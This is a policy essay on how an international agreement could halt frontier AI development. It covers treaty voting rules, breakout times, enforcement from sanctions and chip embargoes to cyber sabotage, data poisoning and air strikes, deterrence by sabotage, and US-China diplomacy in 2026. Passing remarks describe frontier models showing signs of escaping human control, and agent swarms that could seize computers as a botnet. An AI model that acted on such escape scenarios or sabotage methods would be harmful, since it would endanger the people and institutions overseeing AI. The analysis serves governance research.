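The treaty sets no deadline for the finding itself, the stage at which governments on the IAEA's board took three years over Iran's secret plants. A useful amendment would require a vote within, say, 72 hours of the inspectors' report. This would stop governments from postponing the question while they negotiated, though it wouldn't make them vote honestly.

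### A month to negotiate

Forethought proposes a convention that would settle most of the rules once AI was close to an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would make the final judgement that AI had crossed this threshold, after considering warning signs that could include technical test results, investment in AI and unusual economic growth. The US would pause frontier development for a month, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably stopped theirs too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing models.

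The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and other problems that very fast progress would bring, including new weapons, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. The United States would probably still make the final decisions.

There is a good case for the timing. A formal threshold turns a gradual acceleration into an event that politicians can respond to. If the panel chooses the moment well, the danger will be obvious before any country is powerful enough to ignore the others. The United States would also keep most of its lead during the pause, as long as that lead was much longer than a month. If it had the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would still be five months ahead afterward.

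A month is very little time, though. Intelsat's agreements concerned only satellites, yet the interim ones took two years to negotiate and the permanent ones took four, counting the wait for ratification. Forethought hopes that a fixed date for the convention, or at least a fixed trigger, would encourage people to prepare drafts early, and that the delegates could extend the pause if necessary. Delegates might well approve finished drafts in a month. An extension would be harder to get, because every extra week would use up some of the American lead. If the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, it might be nearly over when the convention opened.

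Forethought concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement would work. The other countries would be signing treaties with the United States, which would expect to become far stronger than all of them within months. They would be wise to demand something physical before it resumed training, when they would have the most influence, such as data centres on their own territory or a share of the encryption keys.

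### Deciding before the members vote

Governments can also act faster by delegating a decision, tying it to an automatic trigger, or letting action go ahead unless someone stops it.

Both MIRI drafts delegate to the director-general a 30-day emergency power over the training limit, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of permitted research. The IAEA's director-general works under the board's control and has no comparable power. One official's mistake could make a company's main project illegal overnight. But a needless month's delay does far less harm than a dangerous training run, so it is reasonable to delegate this power for tightening the rules.

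The emergency power doesn't extend to inspections or penalties, so the institution would act faster against companies that already report their work than against secret projects. In the US-China coalition, both governments must also agree on who becomes director-general. If they couldn't agree on a successor, there might be nobody to use the emergency power. CERN's convention lets its Council appoint an acting head when the post is vacant, but that also takes agreement. It would be safer to keep the old director-general in office until both governments had accepted a new one.

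Automatic triggers avoid a vote. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed one for AI companies. Whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In one version, the scheme would be voluntary and rely on public pressure.

Choosing the trigger is difficult. *AI Breakout Time*, published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026, suggests several, including a freeze at the current frontier, a ban on passing some dangerous capability, and a cap on the number of chips that anyone may hold. Inspectors can count chips, but they learn little from the count about what a model can do. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are imprecise. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the work would continue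 with official reassurance. After two or three false alarms, governments would be under heavy pressure to ignore the next alarm.

A calendar-based trigger would be cruder but harder to dispute. The treaty could cut the training limit by two-thirds every year unless both governments voted to leave it alone. Neither government could then weaken the halt by refusing to vote. But if research restrictions worked well and training methods stopped improving, the limit would still fall to about 10^22 FLOP after four years, banning harmless projects that officials would then have to exempt one by one.

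The third method reverses the veto, as snapback did for sanctions on Iran. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses it for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop them. MIRI's drafts borrow challenge inspections from that convention but require the council's approval first. If the drafts used the convention's voting rule, an inspection in China would proceed unless the United States and China both voted against it.

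Governments might use challenge inspections to harass one another or to look at unrelated secrets. The ISIA treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory would help reduce such abuse. Governments might also be afraid to request inspections. No member of the chemical weapons convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 28 years, probably in part because an accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

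An amendment to the ISIA treaty passes if the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. This would speed up uncontroversial changes, but a small government with few AI experts could be bound by a change it had never properly considered.

### Declaring the danger over

A deadlock about ending the halt should leave it in place, since nobody could reverse a mistaken decision to build superintelligence. The US-China council works this way because either government could refuse to end the halt. But a government might refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety. For example, a country that expected to come second once the race resumed would have a motive never to accept evidence that alignment methods worked. A scientific panel could rule on that evidence separately, leaving the final vote to governments. A government that still refused would then at least have to explain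 why in public.

The ISIA treaty makes it too easy to loosen the halt. Exempting a single medical project from the training limit takes two-thirds of the council, but raising the limit for everyone takes only a majority of those voting, once the director-general proposes it. The council can meet with ten of its 15 members, so six votes could be enough. That may be the right number for tightening a limit in an emergency, but the treaty could require at least two-thirds of the full council, including both the United States and China, to raise one.

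## What could be done to a state that breaks the rules?

Enforcement works only if other governments can detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out within the breakout time, which is the time the violator needs to build a dangerous system. The least dangerous measures, such as sanctions, usually take years to work. Apart from a remote off-switch, only sabotage and bombing could stop a training run within days.

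### How much time there would be

Breakout time depends mostly on what the violator already has. A government that threw inspectors out of its declared data centres would expose its violation the same day, but all its chips would already be running. With a million H100s, it could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in 23 days, less than half the time the IAEA took to reach a finding against North Korea.

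A secret project could go unnoticed for longer but would probably have fewer chips. The most worrying case is a hidden site with 100,000 chips. It would need less than eight months to finish its work, while inspectors took years to find the secret nuclear plants in Iraq and Iran.

Nobody knows whether 10^27 operations is enough to build something dangerous. There is better evidence on how closely rivals follow the leading models. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available models. In October Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If a treaty let companies keep developing AI until a warning sign appeared, China might therefore be only months away from whatever had caused the alarm.

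Anyone can download Kimi's weights, so a small state could start from a nearly up-to-date model and train it further. A hundred H100s would reach MIRI's proposed limit on such training in 23 days.

Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned all existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. That is plausible for most countries. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and ten years later its factories still trailed Taiwan's. But the estimate depends on training methods not improving, and countries that make chips today would still have engineers who know how to make them. Dismantling the industry would also deprive everyone of the AI they already use, and Scher and colleagues concluded that the extra time was not clearly worth that loss.

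One possible compromise is for American and Chinese officials to install killswitches in each other's chip clusters. Another version would use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either could cut the time needed to respond to a violation to almost nothing. However, Scher warns that current chips are not secure enough for such controls to work against a hostile state that owns them. Each government would also give its main rival a way to switch off part of its economy during an unrelated crisis.

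### From publicity to bombing

The last column of this table gives rough estimates for stopping a training run that has already begun.

| Measure | Who can use it | Legal ground | Time to stop a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publicity | The institution, or any government with evidence | The treaty; governments need no special permission | Unpredictable; the violator has to give in |
| Loss of votes, profits or access to AI | The institution and its members | The treaty | Months or years, if ever |
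| Economic sanctions | Large economies; the Security Council can make them universal | National law or a Security Council order | Years |
| Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Export laws and the treaty | A few years, as old chips wear out |
| Sabotage | States with strong intelligence services | Disputed; easier to justify against a treaty member | Days, after months or years of preparation |
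| Armed attack | Military powers | Security Council authorisation, self-defence or consent | Hours, after days or weeks of preparation |

Publicizing a violation takes little effort and makes every later step easier. It could also stop a company directly if employees resigned or customers left. Withdrawing benefits works only against a state that values them. Under Intelsat for AGI, an excluded country would lose cheap AI and a share of the profits, which would matter unless it expected to build something better.

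Sanctions can do great economic damage without changing a government's policy. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Russia was still fighting three years later. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, about three years after the toughest American and European oil sanctions began. A state that needed only months to do what the rules forbid could finish before sanctions had much effect.

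Cutting off the violator's supply of chips would be better targeted, because chips are the one thing it cannot do without. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processor for nearly all AI chips, so a few governments could stop the supply. But the violator would keep its existing chips, which last several years. Chipmaking equipment matters for longer, so Scher and colleagues would control its sale more strictly, even among members. They worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

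Sabotage is the mildest measure that could work within weeks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes discusses physical infiltration and cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

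Sabotage has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept adding more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, which did not stop North Korea from building bombs. Such delays could be more useful against AI if inspectors or diplomats used the extra weeks, but a developer could often restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy.

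### When sabotage or force would be legal

International law permits more sabotage than people might expect. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that most of these operations would fall short of a use of force. Some might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide. They find no rule that makes all cyber sabotage illegal, though they do not advocate it.

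A treaty would strengthen the legal case for sabotage. A country that had promised not to train large models could no longer say that training them was entirely its own affair. Breaking the promise would also be unlawful, which could entitle other members to take countermeasures. These are otherwise illegal acts, short of force, intended to make a violator comply. Corn and Jensen think countermeasures would usually be unavailable against ordinary AI research because it breaks no law.

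The case for bombing is much weaker. The UN Charter forbids force except with the target's consent, with Security Council authorisation under Chapter VII or in self-defence. MIRI's drafts invoke self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law* describes how states have increasingly read this to cover some threats before an attack begins. But Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. The Security Council also unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, even though Israel said the reactor would be used to make bombs.

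Defenders of the drafts could reply that the old test makes no sense for superintelligence. If a system might escape control during training, waiting for it to attack would mean waiting until defence was impossible. The argument is serious, but a government could use it to justify bombing any rival's laboratory over a frightening forecast. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to limit the guesswork by presuming that anyone training above the limit without permission is trying to build ASI. Attackers would still have to prove that the training was happening, but not the intent behind it.

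By joining the treaty, states could arguably consent to strikes in advance. The African Union's founding treaty sets a partial precedent by letting the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent would remain valid if a government changed its mind. Both MIRI drafts would also allow strikes on countries that never signed, and so never consented. The legal case for strikes would therefore be weakest against these countries, which are also the ones inspectors would have the least power over.

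Illegality might not prevent an attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American attack on Iran in 2026 had neither Security Council authorisation nor a valid claim of self-defence. But an attacker would want foreign bases, intelligence and help with sanctions afterwards, and more governments would probably offer them if the attack had a sound legal basis.

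Even in a lawful war, attackers must aim at military targets and limit harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers how these rules apply to data centres after attacks on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates. Some local banks said those attacks had caused outages. In 2021, a fire at one Strasbourg data centre took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. Attacking a site used only for AI training would disrupt fewer civilian services, but a violator could put hospital records in the same building to deter an attack.

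### A company or a small state

If a company in Texas or Shenzhen started a forbidden training run, its own government could send the police or cut off the electricity within hours. Both MIRI drafts require members to punish violators at home, and the ISIA treaty proposal suggests considering whether deliberately building ASI should become a crime against humanity. The institution would need to find the run and tell the government. If the government protected the company, the state would effectively be the violator.

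A small state with 10,000 imported chips would need about six years to complete a run of 10^27 operations, and many of the chips might fail before then. That would give sanctions and a chip embargo time to work, especially if the United States and China both supported them. The government would have nowhere else to buy chips, and neither power would have much reason to protect it.

A small state that hosts an enormous foreign-owned data centre is a more difficult case, because its government could seize several hundred thousand chips and immediately have a powerful training cluster. The institution could prepare for this by limiting how many chips each vulnerable country hosts or by requiring killswitches in those countries first. Getting a small host to accept a killswitch would be much easier than getting Washington or Beijing to accept one.

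### A capable state outside the agreement

India and Russia are useful examples because both have nuclear weapons and good engineers, but neither makes the most advanced AI chips. If the United States and China agreed to a halt, India or Russia might continue and catch up in a couple of years.

Cutting off chips would be the best response. Smugglers would get some through, as they have into China, but a frontier project needs very large numbers of them. If the United States and China cooperated, an outsider also couldn't play one against the other. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, only members could buy AI chips or own large clusters of them, which would reward joining as well as punish refusal. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, at least until members decided to stop that too.

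This pressure would probably work on India, which trades heavily with both powers. Russia has already endured years of sanctions and could veto any Security Council action against itself. Bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war. If the embargo failed, the members would have to choose between sabotage and letting the work continue, and they might not know how close the project was to success.

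### The United States or China

Most of the measures in the table depend on the United States, China or both. If either country broke the rules, the institution would have to respond to its most dangerous violator without the help of its strongest enforcer.

If China were the violator, other countries could stop selling it chips. The United States has restricted those sales since 2022, yet Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. A complete embargo would slow China's AI development more, but China makes its own chips and already has many foreign ones. It might also build a dangerous system before those chips wore out.

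If the United States were the violator, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that helps defend them. China could hurt the American economy directly. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two governments reached a truce within months. This is good evidence that China has leverage over the United States. But the two governments were bargaining over tariffs and trade controls, which matter much less than a superintelligence that one side believed would make it permanently dominant.

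An institution could publish the evidence and formally find a violation if its voting rules allowed it. The finding could give other members grounds to suspend the agreement, which the law of treaties allows after a serious breach by one party. But the institution could not coerce the violator. If the finding persuaded Chinese leaders to threaten the United States, or American leaders to threaten China, the coercion would come from a state that might well have acted without the institution.

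### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that rival countries could restrain each other through the threat of sabotage, an idea they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI, or to lose control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs and escalate to destroying data centres. Because each country would expect this, none would try to gain such power.

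MAIM addresses the case that an institution cannot handle, because it requires neither a vote nor the accused state's permission. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so governments should try to make the resulting threats of attack stable. Stokes's report shows that people in Washington are already considering such attacks, but not that the threats would work.

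The main dispute is whether either side could carry out its threats. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could strike hard enough without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to threats against an entire national AI industry. Interrupting one huge training run would take much less force, but it would also gain much less time.

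Rivals would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot detect a new training method, so a country might miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability depends on both sides having enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, conditions that could change quickly.

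Better defences against sabotage could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has the advantage of slowing both countries down, whereas an ordinary race speeds them up. But if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Governments might then have to choose between starting a war and accepting their rival's superintelligence.

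*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues that relies on nearly the opposite threat. Rival AI powers would coexist because each would retaliate if the other attacked its essential AI infrastructure. If that threat were fully credible, nobody would dare sabotage a dangerous project, and MAIM would fail. Wildeford is also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

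An inspectorate could fix some of these problems. A treaty limit would give both governments the same definition of a violation, and inspectors could tell them what was happening at declared sites. Threats of sabotage would then back up the institution where it lacked power. But if one government did sabotage the other, the victim would probably expel the inspectors, as Iran's experience suggests.

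### Rules that work without an enforcer

Many international agreements survive even though no one can force a great power to obey them. Each government keeps its promises because it wants the others to keep theirs. The World Trade Organization, for example, can let a country that wins a dispute raise tariffs on the loser, but it has no police. Scher points out that American and Soviet nuclear treaties had no separate international body to run them.

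This is a good reply to people who think a treaty is worthless unless somebody can bomb the violator. It fits AI particularly well if the Chinese and American governments both believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too. Scher calls superintelligence "self-destructive" for this reason. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain by cheating, and would mainly need reassurance that its rival understood the danger. Much depends on whether leaders in both countries come to believe it.

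Reciprocity is weaker when one side thinks it can win. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed a class of American and Soviet weapons. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019, after years of failed diplomacy. The treaty had still been worth having, and its collapse was not an immediate disaster, because both sides could already destroy each other. With AI, five years would be far too long to wait, and the usual punishment, resuming the forbidden activity, would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

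Governments could respond to a minor breach with limited steps. If China closed one data centre to inspectors, the United States could close a similar one to inspectors and suspend chip sales, while keeping its own training halted. It could reverse both steps when China let the inspectors back in. This would give China a reason to reverse the breach before anyone considered sabotage. Such steps would not help much against a government that already had a million chips and had decided to use them.

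## Would the United States and China support an agency that constrains them?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or to stop a training run. Political scientists have tried to explain when powerful states accept limits on themselves, and their explanations give more hope for an American-led club, or for joint controls on third countries, than for an agency that inspects the United States and China.

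### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry compared the settlements that followed great wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that comes out of a war much stronger than the rest can dominate them, but coercion takes a lot of resources and the others may combine against it. Ikenberry argues that such a state can do better by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power and give weaker states a say, in return for their willing cooperation. The strong state is also planning for its own decline, since rules that suit it may outlast its advantage.

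The United States shared votes in Intelsat with its allies while it still had the lead, which fits this account well. An American president might share control of an AGI project for similar reasons.

The argument is weaker for an agreement with China. Ikenberry thinks democracies make the most credible promises of this kind, because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. In 1945 the United States also bound itself less tightly over war than over trade, keeping a veto in the UN Security Council.

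Self-binding also makes most sense for a leading state that expects its lead to shrink. A government that expects an intelligence explosion to make it permanently dominant has no decline to plan for and would soon hardly need anyone's consent. Ikenberry's bargain would appeal most to Washington if AI turned out to be important but not overwhelming, but then the world would also have less need for a powerful agency.

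### The nonproliferation treaty mainly constrained others

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons because both were better off with fewer nuclear states. Each put pressure on its own friends as well as on neutral countries. In the 1970s, Washington made Taiwan and South Korea give up weapons programmes. In August 1977, Soviet satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from both superpowers and several European governments stopped the test.

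A similar bargain over AI is easy to imagine. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a model that can design a virus, and neither would welcome a third superpower in AI. An agency that kept frontier AI from everyone else would be useful and could probably win both countries' support.

An agency modelled on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty would not secure the exit from AI risk, because the most dangerous projects belong to its sponsors, the United States and China. The treaty let its five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and obliged them only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. An AI agency would have to begin with the data centres of the two countries that created it. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate to constrain third parties, but it gives little reason to think they would accept inspectors themselves.

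The US-Soviet missile treaties are a better precedent because both sides gave up weapons and let in the other's inspectors, though they gave up only weapons they could spare.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to stop arming, even when both would save money by it, because the monitoring needed to show that each side is complying may also reveal how to attack it. If no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, the two governments won't reach a deal even if both sincerely want one. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991, where inspectors thorough enough to prove the weapons were gone would also have learned how to strike at the regime. Those three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

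The 1963 test ban shows how governments get around disputes over inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union, which suspected spying, offered three. They settled on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both then carried out more tests underground than they had above ground.

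With AI, an inspector might learn three kinds of secret:

- Where the data centres are and how their owners protect them, which would help someone planning sabotage or an air strike.
- How a company trains its models, which would help a rival catch up.
- What the military and intelligence services are doing with the same chips.

Inspections would expose different secrets in each country. American companies are ahead, so they have more training methods worth stealing. China would reveal more by declaring its chips, because Washington would learn how many were smuggled and how many were made in Chinese factories, and could tighten its export controls accordingly. Each government could therefore reject the kind of inspection the other prefers for a good reason.

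Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology is spread throughout the economy and its military and civilian forms look alike. AI meets both conditions to a high degree.

Still, the transparency problem is partly an engineering problem. Each country can already see the other's largest data centres by satellite, so declaring them would reveal little. Checking a limit on training computation is less intrusive than checking a limit on what models can do. Devices that report only whether a data centre's work matches its declaration, like the cable monitors that Cankaya and colleagues propose, would limit what inspectors learn. If such devices worked on a large scale, a bargain that is impossible today could become possible even if the governments trusted each other no more than they do now. This is a strong reason to fund the research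 now, before leaders want a treaty.

### When restraint is the rational choice

Martin and Kelly argue in Just Security that restraint is rational for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is.

A simple model shows why, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Martin and Kelly. Suppose a government values winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, a catastrophe at −100 and a world where both sides hold back at zero. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. A worried government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country races and 25 per cent if both do. A confident government thinks these chances are 5 and 10 per cent.

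| What the two countries do | Value to a worried government | Value to a confident government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −12 | +4.5 |
| Its rival races alone | −28 | −14.5 |
| Both race | −25 | −10 |

The worried government does best by copying its rival. It would keep an agreement as long as it believed the other side was keeping it, so an agency would only need to provide good evidence of compliance. The confident government does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although it too would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. An agency would need penalties to hold it to an agreement, or inspectors quick enough to catch a violation before the government gained anything from it.

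With these values, cheating stops being attractive once a government thinks racing alone carries a risk of more than about 9 per cent. Both governments must be this worried, because a worried government will still race if it expects a confident rival to race.

In ordinary diplomacy, a confident government might still hold back because it expects to need its rival's cooperation for decades. That reason applies to tariffs, but much less to a race that the winner expects to end for good. So the most important evidence about Washington and Beijing is what their leaders believe about the danger, and their speeches show only part of what they believe.

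### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi Jinping endorsed "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI, but this agreement set no limits on either country. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

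In July, Reuters' sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side at AI talks in September. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner) reported that the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Chinese state media and commentators saw the talks as a sign of American weakness. They said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026).

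The G7, a group of rich democracies, also discussed an AI coalition led by the United States. Ikenberry's theory would predict something like this, but the discussion was not binding, and a coalition built on the G7 would exclude China.

Pressure for restraint was growing inside the AI companies. In July, some of their employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which showed that they were worried about how fast the technology was advancing. But employees cannot commit their companies to restraint, let alone their governments.

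Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And after the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed three steps:

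1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The essay says that pacing does not mean halting training, and its third step is to attempt coordination, with no institution to carry it out. The essay offers little support for the hope that industry would lobby for an international agency.

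On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and would "encourage it, not rein it in". Other leaders wanted more oversight, though not all of them wanted less AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accusing technology companies of bypassing the UN. It also reports that Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit models and confirmed that France meant to join the race to build them.

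Xi was in Washington that same week. On the morning of their main meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed at the summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The dialogue's name overstates its content, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

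CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. This assessment is fair, because a channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it would not stop anyone from building those agents.

Trump ruled out more than that as soon as the summit ended. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming. He also objected to sharing the technology with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* contrasts this with the lawmakers and technology executives who by then wanted AI to slow down. In the model above, Trump's position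 is that of a very confident government.

Three days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still be useful to a future agency, since companies used to auditors would find inspectors easier to accept.

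### What China supports

China's government speaks much more favourably of international rules than the US government does. It wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and more than 140 states co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. It has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

None of this requires China to give up much. The UN's AI bodies have no power over it, and it has a veto in the Security Council. China also trails the United States in AI, and a country that is behind usually gains from rules that slow the leader. China insists that each country choose its own AI technology, which is hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

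In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but the party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials how it thinks, so the essay is better evidence of what Chinese leaders believe than a speech to foreigners would be. If they do believe these warnings, China may be moving towards the worried column of the table.

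### The Shenzhen summit and after

Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, a week before the leaders met again. The two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

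Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

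Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping such a promise, and the promise does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

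BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement. But Trump said the leaders had not gone into what superintelligence means, and it is hard to enforce guardrails around something undefined. The United States had also tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled.

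At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and asked for both more coordination with China and continued export controls. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and proposes American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was a real sacrifice, unlike most of what governments offered in 2026, but the company can reverse it at any time.

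### How a shock could change this

Governments can act quickly when they are frightened. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped produce a hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial test ban, both within ten months. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

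An AI disaster could have a similar effect. Draft treaties already exist, and the two governments could settle most of the terms at the regular meeting their officials now hold. Washington has also shown that it can control its own companies. The Washington Examiner reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A president who can do that could probably stop a training run within days. Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, but he might change his mind if an incident shut down American hospitals.

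The same precedents suggest that governments would first sign agreements to share information. After Chernobyl they quickly agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but they took until 1994 to adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations, and it gives no one the right to inspect or close a reactor. The 1963 agreements also avoided inspections. Since the United States and China have already agreed to notify each other about AI incidents, a moderate shock might only lead them to improve how they do so.

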